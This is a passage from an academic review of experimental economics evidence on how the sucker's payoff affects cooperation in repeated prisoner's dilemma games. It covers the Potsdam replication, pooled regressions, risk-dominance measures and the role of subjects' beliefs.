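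They also refined their result by keeping only histories of play after which some equilibrium continuation could still give both players at least what they could have guaranteed themselves by always defecting. Breitmoser objects that even players who follow an equilibrium will sometimes produce excluded histories if they randomise, especially in short games.

Another problem with the filter is that it discards lone first-round cooperation when S is low and keeps it when S is high, which would create a difference in measured cooperation even if subjects behaved identically. Suppose one player cooperates alone in round one of the game with P = 80. At S = 0, that player is 80 points short of what always defecting would have earned. Each later round can make up at most 20 points, even if the partner cooperates and the player defects, and the expected number of later rounds is three. The player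 can therefore expect to recover at most 60 points, so every history that starts this way fails the test. At S = 70, the player is only 10 points short and could expect to recover 30 by returning to mutual cooperation. The unfiltered first-round rates in the table avoid this problem.

Because the design is within-subject, a subject who has just played 11 supergames among defectors may start the next game expecting more defection, whatever its payoffs. Dal Bó and Fréchette avoid this contamination by keeping only the games that subjects played before the first change of treatment. None of the 20 subjects who played (0.5, 3.5) at δ = 0.5 played it first, so its near-total lack of cooperation may partly reflect their earlier games. Subjects who see only one payoff change may also guess that the experimenter expects them to react to it.

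### The Potsdam replication

Andres avoided both problems by giving each subject only one value of S. His main reason was that some subjects could chat before each supergame, and he did not want them to discuss the purpose of the experiment. Of the 132 students, 72 played without chat, 30 with S = 70 and 42 with S = 0. The instructions called the two actions A and B rather than cooperation and defection.

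The p-values in the next table come from one-sided rank tests of whether cooperation was higher with S = 70.

| Supergame | First round, S = 70 | First round, S = 0 | p | All rounds, S = 70 | All rounds, S = 0 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 36% | 0.375 | 52% | 25% | 0.012 |
| 2 | 43% | 21% | 0.135 | 39% | 15% | 0.036 |
| 3 | 50% | 19% | 0.021 | 46% | 12% | 0.017 |
| 4 | 53% | 17% | 0.035 | 43% | 11% | 0.024 |
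| 5 | 53% | 19% | 0.032 | 39% | 10% | 0.019 |
| All five | 51% | 22% | 0.025 | 44% | 15% | 0.007 |

The overall difference in first-round cooperation, 29 percentage points, is close to the 31 points in the 2011 data. Cooperation was higher in Potsdam, at 51 and 22 percent, compared with 35 and 4 percent in the 2011 data. This may be partly because the 2011 estimates leave out early supergames, but the Potsdam rates were still 53 and 19 percent in the fifth supergame. The effect of S seems to vary less between laboratories than the level of cooperation does.

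The difference grew with practice because first-round cooperation fell by almost half after the first supergame when S = 0, but ended where it had started when S = 70. Andres cites an experiment with larger groups playing in continuous time, in which the sucker's payoff also affected cooperation only in late supergames.

In the first supergame, the all-round rates differ significantly although the first-round rates do not. If every subject had played Grim or Always Defect, first-round rates of 53 and 36 percent would have led to all-round rates of about 34 and 19 percent, but the actual rates were 52 and 25 percent. With S = 70, subjects evidently kept cooperating in many cases where Grim would have stopped, perhaps because cooperating against a defector lowered their payoff by only 10 points per round. By the fifth supergame, the actual rates were much closer to this benchmark (39 percent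 against a predicted 34, and 10 against 7). A high sucker's payoff may therefore have helped sustain cooperation as well as start it early on, but once subjects had experience, most of the difference was already present in the first round. This evidence is only suggestive, because average rates do not track individual pairs.

Subjects in the same matching group of six affect one another, so only the groups are independent observations. Five groups had S = 70 and seven had S = 0, which makes 35 possible pairs with one group from each treatment. If each group counts as one observation, p = 0.025 for first rounds means that the group with S = 70 cooperated more in about 30 of the 35 pairs, and p = 0.007 for all rounds means that it did so in about 33. Cooperation rates in the two treatments therefore overlap little, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The means and standard deviations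 that Andres reports give a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 55 points for the 29-point difference.

The one-sided tests are defensible because Andres preregistered the prediction that cooperation would be higher with S = 70. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, to 0.05 for first rounds and 0.014 for all rounds, and first-round cooperation would differ significantly only in the third supergame. The agreement between the two experiments is stronger evidence for an effect than either experiment alone.

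### Extreme payoffs and a conspicuous zero

The change in S is very large in both experiments. It raises ℓ from 1 to 8, while no other game among the 32 that Dal Bó and Fréchette list has an ℓ above 3.5, and most have an ℓ below 2. A drop of 29 points over seven units of ℓ averages about four points per unit, an effect that would be hard to detect with a more ordinary change in S. But the first unit could matter much more than the last, so the average may be misleading.

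The loss is so large partly because the reward for cooperation is so small. Andres paid one euro for every 180 points, so each player earned less than 6 cents more per round from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, while cooperating with a defector at S = 0 cost 44 cents. Over five supergames of average length, two players who always cooperated would each have earned about €1.11 more than two who always defected. Average earnings were €14.83, including a €5 fee for showing up. With so little to gain, some subjects may have seen no point in risking cooperation, and a lower S may have been enough to make them defect. The result should carry over to games with a larger reward and a proportionally larger loss if only g and ℓ matter, but it may not if people respond to the size of the reward itself.

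People may also try harder to avoid earning nothing than to avoid earning, say, 10 points, and at S = 0 someone who cooperates with a defector earns nothing in that round. Andres's comprehension quiz may have drawn further attention to the sucker's payoff, because it asked subjects what they would earn from mutual cooperation, from mutual defection and from cooperating with a defector, but not what they would earn by defecting on a cooperator. Subjects in both treatments answered the same questions, so the quiz cannot explain the difference by itself, but it could have made them more sensitive to S.

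An experimenter could test the role of zero by adding 20 points to every payoff. This would give T = 120, R = 110 and P = 100, with S = 90 or 20, and leave g and ℓ unchanged. If the difference in cooperation shrank, the zero was responsible for part of it. An analysis of pooled data found no detectable effect of the constants used to shift payoffs, which makes a role for zero less likely, but it did not look at zero payoffs in particular.

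Finally, changing S alone changes both the risk of cooperating and the effect of cooperating on the pair's total earnings. Compared with mutual defection, a lone cooperator raises the pair's total when S = 70 and lowers it when S = 0. A subject who wants to maximize that total therefore has a reason to cooperate even with a known defector when S = 70, and a strong reason not to when S = 0. The two experiments thus provide stronger evidence that the sucker's payoff affects cooperation than they do about why it has that effect.

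### Values of S between the extremes

An experiment with only two values of S can show that cooperation falls as S falls, but not the shape of the decline. Several accounts fit the rates at S = 70 and S = 0 but predict different rates in between. The next table shows the first-round cooperation rates that four simple rules would give for other values of S, with the Potsdam averages of 51 and 22 percent held fixed.

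| S | ℓ | Equal drop per unit of ℓ | Drop in proportion to SizeBAD | Switch at the risk-dominance threshold | Only zero matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 60 | 2 | 47% | 41% | on the border | 51% |
| 40 | 4 | 39% | 30% | 22% | 51% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 25% | 22% | 51% |
| 0 | 8 | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

The rules differ most at S = 40, where their predicted cooperation rates range from 22 to 51 percent, so a single extra treatment at that value could rule out some of them. If cooperation stayed near 51 percent, the effect in the two existing experiments would be due to earning nothing rather than to a lower sucker's payoff in general. If cooperation had already fallen to about 22 percent, risk dominance would look like a real threshold, and lowering S further would make no difference.

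Telling the intermediate cases apart would take far more subjects. The cooperation rates of groups in Potsdam had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. At that level of variation, an experimenter needs eight or nine groups of six per treatment for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 29-point difference in a two-sided test. Detecting the difference between 39 and 30 percent with the same probability would take more than 70 groups per treatment. More supergames per subject would somewhat reduce the number of groups needed, since part of the variation comes from the small number of choices in each group.

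No experiment on the two-player game appears to have varied S alone over three or more values. The data Dal Bó and Fréchette collected include games with δ = 0.75 and g = 1 from four papers, with ℓ values of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 8. Cooperation stops being risk dominant at ℓ = 2, but none of these games has ℓ between 1 and 8. Even a comparison across laboratories would therefore miss the range where the rules in the table differ.

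A newer experiment from Potsdam also has only two values of S, but its payoffs are less extreme. Andres, Bruttel and Nithammer (2024), in *Payoffs, Beliefs, and Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, set T = 80, R = 75 and P = 50 and changed S from 45 to 25, which raises ℓ from 0.2 to 1. Mutual cooperation pays 50% more than mutual defection, and S is never zero. A third game keeps S at 45 and raises T to 100, which increases the gain from defecting by as much as lowering S increases the loss.

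Subjects choose between Grim and Always Defect once for each of nine discount factors, from 0.1 to 0.9. The game continues with payoffs that shrink each round instead of ending at random. The experimenters tell each subject the probability of being matched with someone who chose Grim, which is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. In the two earlier experiments, a lower S could discourage cooperation both by reducing what subjects earn when they cooperate with a defector and by making them expect more defection. Here the stated probability is the same for both values of S, so only the payoff changes.

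The outcome is the lowest discount factor at which a subject chooses Grim. For a player who cares only about expected points, lowering S should raise this threshold from 0.29 to 0.55 if the stated probability is 0.5, but only from 0.18 to 0.24 if it is 0.9. Andres and colleagues planned for 250 subjects and finished collecting data in February 2024, but their registry entry contains no results. Because subjects commit to a whole strategy, the design can measure how S affects the decision to start cooperating but not whether people keep cooperating.

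## Evidence pooled across experiments

Data pooled from many experiments cover far more subjects and a wider range of games than the two experiments that changed S alone, but most of the pooled games also differ in g, δ or where people played them.

For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette collected the raw data from economics papers in which fixed pairs played a two-action prisoner's dilemma, saw each other's moves, and faced the same payoffs and δ throughout a supergame. They included papers published before 2014, plus some of their own. The fifteen papers that qualified cover 32 treatments, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Six of the treatments are single-round games (δ = 0).

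With the raw data, they could compare subjects with equal experience. Supergame 7 is the last one that all 32 treatments include, and only 14 treatments and 1,030 subjects remain in supergame 15. Because 73 percent of the subjects come from papers that one or both of them co-wrote, they also repeated their analysis without those papers.

### The effect of one more unit of loss

Dal Bó and Fréchette used a probit regression, which converts a weighted sum of g, ℓ and δ into a probability, to estimate how first-round cooperation depends on the three. The table gives the estimated change in cooperation, in percentage points, for a game with average parameters, with standard errors in brackets.

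| One more unit of | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (ℓ) | −5.6 (1.5) | −8.4 (3.5) | −14.4 (7.5) |
| Gain (g) | −8.0 (1.5) | −12.2 (3.1) | −15.6 (4.6) |

A higher loss is associated with less cooperation at every stage, although the estimate for supergame 15 is significant only at the 10 percent level. Raising ℓ by one unit means lowering S by R − P, which is ten points in Andres's game.

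The effect of the loss seems to grow steadily with experience, but part of the growth comes from a change in the sample, because some sessions ended before the later supergames. Dal Bó and Fréchette also ran the regression on only the sessions that reached supergame 15. In these, one more unit of ℓ changed cooperation by +1.7 points in supergame 1 (not significantly different from zero), −12.7 in supergame 7 and −14.4 in supergame 15, so the effect had nearly reached its full size by supergame 7. In Potsdam, too, the gap between the two values of S widened with practice.

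Andres's data are not in the pool, so they can test the pooled estimates. For his payoffs, the regression for supergame 7 predicts 51 percent cooperation at S = 70 and 6 percent at S = 0. The actual rates in his fifth and last supergame were 53 and 19 percent. The regression for supergame 1 predicts 53 and 18 percent, and the actual rates were 53 and 36. Both regressions are accurate to within about 2 percentage points for the small loss but predict too little cooperation for the large one. They assume that each unit increase in ℓ changes the weighted sum by the same amount, whether ℓ rises from 0 to 1 or from 7 to 8, and the pool contains very little data at high ℓ to check this.

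### How few subjects faced a large loss

Only three of the repeated-game treatments in the pool have an ℓ above 2, and all three come from Blonski and colleagues' 2011 experiment. The table shows first-round cooperation in supergame 7.

| δ | g | ℓ | Subjects | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 20 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 20 | 30% |

These 60 people are about 3 percent of the subjects who played repeated games. The rates correspond to zero, one and six cooperators. Each of the three treatments had a single session, in which subjects learned from one another, so the evidence on large losses comes from only three groups. No repeated game in the pool has an ℓ between 2 and 3.5 or between 3.5 and 8.

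One other treatment has an ℓ above 2, a single-round game with ℓ = 3 that 424 people played. They make up more than a sixth of the pool, so they considerably influence the estimated effect of ℓ in supergames 1 and 7. But a single-round game offers no future cooperation to gain, and defection is the better choice whatever S is, so a regression that includes these subjects partly measures something other than the risk of starting a cooperative relationship.

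The data for supergame 15 include no subjects who faced a large loss, because Blonski and colleagues' subjects played at most 11 supergames under their first treatment. The largest ℓ left in the pool is 2, so the figure of −14.4 points applies only to small and moderate losses. It would be a mistake to multiply it by seven to predict the effect of raising ℓ from 1 to 8.

For small losses the evidence is better. At δ = 0.75 and g = 1, the pool has four values of ℓ, and first-round cooperation in supergame 7 falls as ℓ rises:

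| ℓ | SizeBAD | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0% |

Cooperation falls by 19 percentage points as ℓ rises from 0.25 to 1, and by another 40 as ℓ rises from 1 to 8. The first drop is more than four times as steep per unit of ℓ, but the two are almost equally steep relative to SizeBAD, at about 8.6 points for each 0.1 increase. The steep drop at low ℓ suggests that modest changes in S matter when S is close to P. The close match with SizeBAD may be partly luck, because the rates come from different laboratories and cooperation cannot fall below zero.

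### Why changing the reward cannot isolate the loss

In one of the largest experiments in the pool, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students at New York University play six games, with three sessions for each. They kept T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 throughout and varied R and δ. The cooperation rates in the table are for first rounds.

| δ | R | g | ℓ | SizeBAD | First supergame | All supergames |
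|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

At δ = 0.75, raising R from 32 to 40 increased cooperation over all supergames by 35 points. No statistical method can divide the credit between the lower gain and the lower loss using these data alone. Since 1 + g = (T − P)/(R − P) and ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P), the ratio of 1 + g to ℓ is (T − P)/(P − S), which does not contain R. In this experiment the ratio is 25/13, so

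g = (25/13)ℓ − 1

for any value of R. Every unit by which a higher reward lowers ℓ also lowers g by 1.92 units. A person who ignored the loss and cared only about the gain could behave in exactly the same way as someone who cared about both.

The experiment shows that the equilibrium threshold is not enough to predict cooperation. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in five of the six games, but cooperation in those five ranged from 19 to 85 percent. How far δ is above the threshold does not explain the differences either. With δ = 0.5 and R = 48, δ is 0.42 above the threshold, and cooperation was 39 percent. With δ = 0.75 and R = 40, δ is only 0.35 above it, but cooperation was 61 percent. SizeBAD, which includes the loss ℓ, is 0.38 in the first game and 0.27 in the second, which predicts the right order. This supports a role for the loss only indirectly, because a measure without ℓ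 that gave more weight to δ could also predict that order.

Experience widened the differences between games. Where cooperation was risk dominant, it rose from 47 percent in supergames that began within a session's first ten rounds to 71 percent in those that began after about 110 rounds. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31 to 22 percent. However, in three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, it was lower at the end than at the start.

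More data of this kind would not isolate the effect of S. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with learning algorithms, using new human treatments with R = 40 and 48 at δ = 0.9 and 0.95. These treatments had the same T, P and S as the 2011 experiment, so they have the same fixed relation between g and ℓ.

### Do the gain and the loss have equal weight?

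If the gain and the loss have equal weight, as Blonski and colleagues' fifth axiom assumes, one more unit of ℓ should reduce cooperation as much as one more unit of g. In the main pooled estimates, the loss has about 70 percent of the effect of the gain in supergames 1 and 7, and 92 percent in supergame 15. Taken literally, a ratio of 0.7 matches the theory's prediction for players who think their partner will cooperate with a probability of 0.59.

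However, the ratio depends heavily on how one analyses the data. The next table shows the estimated effect of the loss divided by that of the gain, for the main estimates and three of Dal Bó and Fréchette's robustness checks.

| Analysis | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Comparing treatments only within the same paper | 0.76 | 1.46 | 1.75 |
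| One observation per treatment and paper | 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Without Dal Bó and Fréchette's own papers | no ratio | 2.29 | no ratio |

In each of the two cells without a ratio, one estimate has the wrong sign. With the authors' own papers excluded, a higher gain appears to raise cooperation slightly in supergame 1, and a higher loss appears to raise it in supergame 15. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero.

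The ratios vary so much because games with a large gain usually have a large loss as well. Across the 14 treatments left in supergame 15, the correlation between g and ℓ is 0.89. The within-paper estimate for that supergame, 1.75, is especially weak because only two treatments, which Anna Dreber and colleagues ran in 2008 with 50 subjects in all, make it possible to separate the loss from the gain. Dal Bó and Fréchette's two large experiments have the same fixed relation between g and ℓ, and most of the other papers contribute only one treatment, which allows no within-paper comparison.

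Supergame 7 provides better evidence because it includes Blonski and colleagues' treatments, in which g and ℓ vary more independently. The ratios there range from 0.69 to 2.29. In the main estimates, the effects of the gain and the loss differ by 3.8 points, and each effect has a standard error of more than 3 points. These results are compatible with equal weights, but also with the loss counting 1.5 times as much as the gain. The pooled data rule out with some confidence only a weight of zero on the loss, which is the weight it has in the equilibrium threshold.

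A later and larger pool suggests that the loss may count for more than equal weight allows. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) dropped the single-round games from the survey's data and added four newer papers, for a total of 161 sessions, 2,612 subjects and 232,298 choices. In their online appendix, they regressed cooperation after the first round on g, ℓ, δ and the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold. One more unit of ℓ lowered cooperation by 3.9 points beyond any effect through that distance, and one more unit of g lowered it by 1.1. Neither would have a further effect if the distance captured everything that matters about the payoffs. This is a reason to doubt equal weight but not a refutation, because the result concerns later rounds and the axiom is about whether cooperation arises at all.

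There may be no single correct weight, because in the theory it depends on what players believe. For their newer Potsdam experiment, Andres and colleagues calculate how much equal increases in g and ℓ should raise the lowest δ at which a subject cooperates. The effects are equal only if the subject has an even chance of meeting a cooperative partner. If the chance is 0.9, g has about five times the effect of ℓ (0.32 against 0.06), and if it is 0.1, ℓ has more than three times the effect of g (0.24 against 0.07). The ratio estimated from a pool of optimistic and pessimistic groups will therefore depend on the proportion of each.

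### Three predictors compared

Dal Bó and Fréchette compared three ways to combine the payoffs and δ into one number: the distance of δ from the equilibrium threshold, its distance from the risk-dominance threshold, and SizeBAD. They first asked only whether cooperation is more common when δ is above each threshold. The table shows first-round cooperation.

| Supergame | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium | Not risk dominant | Risk dominant |
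|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 51% | 36% | 54% |
| 7 | 14% | 49% | 16% | 56% |
| 15 | 17% | 53% | 20% | 63% |

Most of the games above the equilibrium threshold are also above the risk-dominance threshold, which makes the equilibrium threshold seem to predict cooperation better than it does. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder separate out the games that are above only the equilibrium threshold. In their pool, cooperation over all rounds averages 10.5 percent where it cannot be an equilibrium, 18.6 percent where it can be an equilibrium but is not risk dominant, and 53.6 percent where it is risk dominant. Passing the equilibrium threshold therefore goes with an increase of 8 points, and passing the risk-dominance threshold, the only one of the two that includes S, goes with a further 35.

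Cooperation still varies a great deal among games above the risk-dominance threshold. In two such games with δ = 0.875, cooperation in the seventh supergame was 86 percent when g and ℓ were both 0.33, but 30 percent when g was 0.5 and ℓ was 3.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also estimated how cooperation changes with the distance from the threshold. In games where cooperation is risk dominant, an extra 0.1 of distance goes with about 10 more points of cooperation in supergame 7 and 17 more in supergame 15. In games where it is not, the same 0.1 goes with only about 2 points. The pattern is similar for SizeBAD, where a reduction of 0.1 goes with 9 more points of cooperation in supergame 7 if cooperation is risk dominant and 4 more if it is not, but this difference is not statistically significant. Lowering S should therefore reduce cooperation most while cooperation is still risk dominant,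 because once S is low enough that few people cooperate, cooperation can't fall much further.

The distance from the equilibrium threshold is the least useful of the three predictors here because it ignores the sucker's payoff. The survey finds that it predicts cooperation poorly in games where cooperating with a defector brings a large loss.

Choosing between the other two measures is harder. In supergame 7, the correlation between SizeBAD and the distance from the risk-dominance threshold is −0.92, so a game that is favourable on one measure is nearly always favourable on the other. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that they cannot reliably compare the two with these data.

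A few treatments do set the two measures against each other. The clearest pair uses Dal Bó and Fréchette's own payoffs:

| Game | Distance above risk-dominance threshold | SizeBAD | Cooperation, supergame 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5, R = 48 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 49% |
| δ = 0.9, R = 32 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 30% |

SizeBAD is clearly lower in the second game, which should mean more cooperation there, but cooperation was 19 points lower. The distance from the threshold is slightly greater in the first game, which correctly implies more cooperation there, but not such a large gap. More than 150 people played each game, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but two games are too few to show which measure is better in general. In the larger pool, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried SizeBAD in place of the distance from the risk-dominance threshold and got slightly less accurate predictions. Using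 that distance alone, they predicted average cooperation in sessions not used in the estimation with 63 percent less squared error than by guessing the overall average.

For the sucker's payoff itself, the choice between these two measures matters less than it seems. If only S changes, both always move in the direction of less cooperation as S falls. At δ = 0.75 and g = 1, the values that both Andres and Blonski and colleagues used, the formulas reduce to

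SizeBAD = 1/2 − 2 × (δ − risk-dominance threshold).

When δ and g are fixed, each measure is a linear function of the other as S varies. Adding more values of S to the design would show the shape of the decline in cooperation, but not which measure predicts it better. Comparing the measures requires changing δ or g as well.

### Starting cooperation and continuing it

The pooled data also suggest that payoffs affect cooperation more in the first round than after both players have cooperated. In their appendix, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divide the data at 0.13 above the risk-dominance threshold. First-round cooperation was 32 percent in the less favourable games and 70 percent in the more favourable ones. After a round in which both players cooperated, players cooperated again 95.0 percent of the time in the less favourable games and 97.1 percent in the more favourable ones.

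That small difference matters more for a pair than for an individual, because either player can end cooperation. If the two players' choices are independent, both continue with a probability of about 0.90 in the less favourable games and 0.94 in the more favourable ones. After three more rounds, 74 and 84 percent of the pairs, respectively, would still have cooperated without a break. This gap is considerable, though much smaller than the gap in the first round.

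Their regressions give a rough estimate of the effect of the loss, ℓ. Among subjects whose first round ended the same way, raising ℓ from 1 to 2 in a game with g = 1 lowers predicted cooperation in the rest of the supergame by a little under 3 percentage points. In the survey's data, by the seventh supergame, one more unit of ℓ lowers first-round cooperation by about 8 percentage points. The loss therefore affects cooperation mostly through the first round. The outcome of the first round explains 58 percent of the variation in subjects' later cooperation, and adding the payoffs and δ raises this by less than one percentage point.

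These comparisons may understate how much the loss affects whether people keep cooperating, because those who cooperate despite a large loss may be unusually determined cooperators. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2026), in *Individual strategy choice in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, account for differences between people by sorting subjects into defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. They similarly find that changing the game mainly changes how many people belong to each type and has little effect on how the cooperative types behave after the first round. Their result concerns changes in the game in general and does not isolate the effect of S.

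### Registered experiments without results

Two registered experiments would fill some of the gaps in the pooled data, but neither registry entry contains results.

Fang (2023), in *Cooperation in repeated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, registered a study at the University of Nottingham with four payoff tables and 40 pairs for each. Two of the tables have g = 1 but differ in ℓ (0.5 and 3), so comparing them would isolate the effect of the normalised loss. However, each pair plays only one game of exactly 100 rounds. The known last round can undermine cooperation, and subjects cannot use what they learn from one partner when playing another.

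Jagau (2019), in *Stag Hunt at the Prison*, registered the experiment that would come closest to showing how cooperation declines as S falls. In the plan, 384 subjects at the University of California, Irvine, were to play 17 supergames each, all at one of four values of S. Cooperation carries little risk at the highest value and a great deal at the lowest. The two middle values are just above and just below the point where cooperation stops being risk dominant. Cooperation should drop sharply between them if that point is a threshold, but should barely change if cooperation declines smoothly with risk. All four treatments would use the same sequences of supergame lengths, so chance differences in length could not be mistaken for an effect of S.

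Jagau also planned to test the theory on individuals. Before the repeated game, subjects would make choices in 18 one-shot coordination games, in which one option pays more if both players choose it and the other is safer. As the possible loss from the first option grows, more people should switch to the safe one. The point at which a subject switches measures how much risk that person will accept for a better joint outcome. If the same willingness to take risks determines cooperation in the repeated game, the switching point should predict who cooperates in the first round at each value of S.

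Each value of S would have four sessions of 24 people. Subjects in a session would meet many of the same partners, so each value would have only four independent groups. The experiment could detect a large drop between the two middle values but would probably miss a small one. Jagau scheduled the sessions to end in February 2020, but the registry still lists the study as in development.

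## Why the sucker's payoff matters: beliefs, experience and preferences

According to the leading explanation, a lower sucker's payoff discourages cooperation because people fear that their partner will defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest this as a reason why ℓ affects cooperation. If the explanation is right, people's choices should correlate with what they expect their partner to do, and S should stop affecting their choices once they know what the partner will do.

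### What subjects expected

In Potsdam, Andres asked subjects to state on a slider how likely their partner was to cooperate. They answered just after making their first-round choice and before seeing the partner's. He asked only in the first and last of the five supergames, to avoid influencing other choices, and did not pay for accuracy. These are the answers from the treatments without chat:

| | S = 70, first supergame | S = 0, first supergame | S = 70, last supergame | S = 0, last supergame |
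|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stated chance | 55% | 35% | 41% | 16% |
| Median stated chance | 65% | 30% | 43% | 1% |
| Actual first-round cooperation | 53% | 36% | 53% | 19% |
| Break-even belief | 33% | 80% | 33% | 80% |

The average belief is above the break-even belief in both supergames at S = 70 and far below it at S = 0. A player who held the average belief and cared only about expected points would therefore cooperate at S = 70 and defect at S = 0.

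Individual choices mostly fit too. In the first supergame at S = 70, the more optimistic half of the subjects all put the chance at about 65 percent or higher, which made cooperation worthwhile for them. Of these 15 subjects, 14 cooperated, compared with 2 of the 15 in the more pessimistic half. At S = 0, only 1 of the 21 more pessimistic subjects cooperated in the first supergame, and none did in the last.

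But some people cooperated when their stated beliefs were too low to justify it. The mean, median and standard deviation at S = 0 imply that at most 12 of the 42 subjects put the chance at 80 percent or more in the first supergame, yet 15 cooperated. In the last supergame, at most 5 were that confident, and 8 cooperated. These subjects either valued something besides expected points, made mistakes, or did not think hard about the question on beliefs, which was unpaid.

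The order of the questions is a bigger problem. A subject who has just defected may justify it by saying that the partner will defect too. Beliefs and choices would then be strongly linked even if subjects formed the beliefs after choosing. The data are consistent with the fear explanation, but they do not show that fear caused the defections.

### Two effects of S

S affected what subjects expected as well as how much they lost if they were wrong. In the first round, before anyone had met a partner, the average belief that a partner would cooperate was 19 percentage points lower at S = 0. Subjects had not yet influenced one another, so each of the 72 counts as an independent observation, and the difference is more than two and a half standard errors. The average beliefs were also accurate, within about two points of the actual cooperation rate in each treatment. Subjects seem to have foreseen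 that a low sucker's payoff would make others less willing to cooperate.

To separate the two effects, the next table shows how many more points per supergame a player should expect from Grim than from Always Defect for each combination of average belief and sucker's payoff.

| Stated chance that the partner cooperates | S = 70 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (held at S = 70, first supergame) | +6 | −25 |
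| 35% (held at S = 0, first supergame) | +1 | −45 |
| 41% (held at S = 70, last supergame) | +2 | −39 |
| 16% (held at S = 0, last supergame) | −5 | −64 |

Most of the change comes from the payoff itself. Even with the more optimistic beliefs from the other treatment, cooperating at S = 0 would have had a lower expected payoff than defecting. The change in beliefs accounts for fewer points, but by the last supergame the average subject at S = 0 was too pessimistic to cooperate even if S had been 70. If an experimenter then raised S from 0 to 70, cooperation might stay low for a while, because subjects would first have to discover that others had become more willing to cooperate.

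### How experience widens the gap

First-round cooperation held steady at S = 70 but fell at S = 0, and the earnings of cooperators and defectors can explain this difference. Suppose everyone plays either Grim or Always Defect. At S = 70, where 53 percent play Grim, a Grim player earns an average of 337 points per supergame and a defector earns 331. At S = 0, where 36 percent play Grim, a Grim player earns 283 and a defector earns 327.

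At S = 0, then, a subject who tries cooperation usually earns less than by defecting. As some of these subjects stop cooperating, those who continue meet even more defectors. By the second supergame, when 21 percent cooperated, the expected disadvantage of cooperating had grown from 44 to 59 points. At S = 70, cooperation earns slightly more than defection as long as more than a third of partners cooperate, so subjects have no such reason to stop cooperating.

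The break-even belief is thus also a tipping point for a group. At S = 70, a group that starts with few cooperators should drift towards defection, and a group that starts with many should stay cooperative. The standard deviation of cooperation rates across the five Potsdam groups rose from 8 percentage points in the first supergame to 27 in the last. A tipping point would produce such a spread, but chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 20 points in groups of six, so the evidence is weak.

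At S = 70, subjects' average belief that their partners would cooperate fell from 55 to 41 percent, although first-round cooperation did not fall. One possible reason is that subjects were thinking of their partners' behaviour over whole supergames. Cooperation across all rounds of the last supergame was 39 percent, close to the average answer.

The pooled data show the same kind of learning on a larger scale. Dal Bó and Fréchette analysed how 45,991 first-round choices depended on the previous supergame. Subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their last partner had started by cooperating, even though the next partner was usually a different person. They were also 6 points more likely to cooperate after a supergame of 15 rounds than after one of 5. The estimates control for each subject's very first choice, so they do not simply reflect some people being more cooperative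 than others.

Long supergames help cooperation because a Grim player who meets a defector loses out in only one round, while the gain from meeting another cooperator grows with every round. How much they help depends on S. In Andres's game, each round of mutual cooperation earns 10 points more than mutual defection. One such round makes up for the loss from cooperating alone once when S = 70, but it takes eight when S = 0.

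In the same regression, one more unit of ℓ lowered cooperation by another 4 points after accounting for the previous partner's choice, the supergame's length and, where cooperation is risk dominant, SizeBAD. A higher g had no significant further effect. The loss therefore seems to affect cooperation in some way that these variables don't capture. Part of this effect could arise because the regression leaves out SizeBAD where cooperation is not risk dominant, and those games include the ones with the largest losses.

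### Learning from payoffs instead of beliefs

People can learn to avoid cooperation without forming any belief about their partners. They may simply repeat what has paid off and drop what has not. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built a model of this kind, in which the probability of cooperating in the first round of a supergame is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with

x = −0.268 + 1.291 × (δ − risk-dominance threshold) + experience.

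Experience starts at zero. After each supergame, the model adds 0.182 times the player's total payoff to experience if the player began by cooperating, and subtracts it if the player began by defecting. Payoffs are measured in units of R − P, with mutual defection as zero. After the first round of a supergame, everyone follows the same fixed rule, which depends only on what happened in the previous round.

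The sucker's payoff makes little difference at first but a large one after a bad experience. For Andres's payoffs, the formula gives 46 percent cooperation in the first supergame at S = 70 and 39 percent at S = 0. The table shows the probability of cooperating in the second supergame after a four-round first supergame, assuming that both players defect from round two on unless both cooperated in round one.

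| First supergame | S = 70 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated throughout | 64% | 57% |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | 42% | 13% |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | 37% | 30% |
| Both defected | 46% | 39% |

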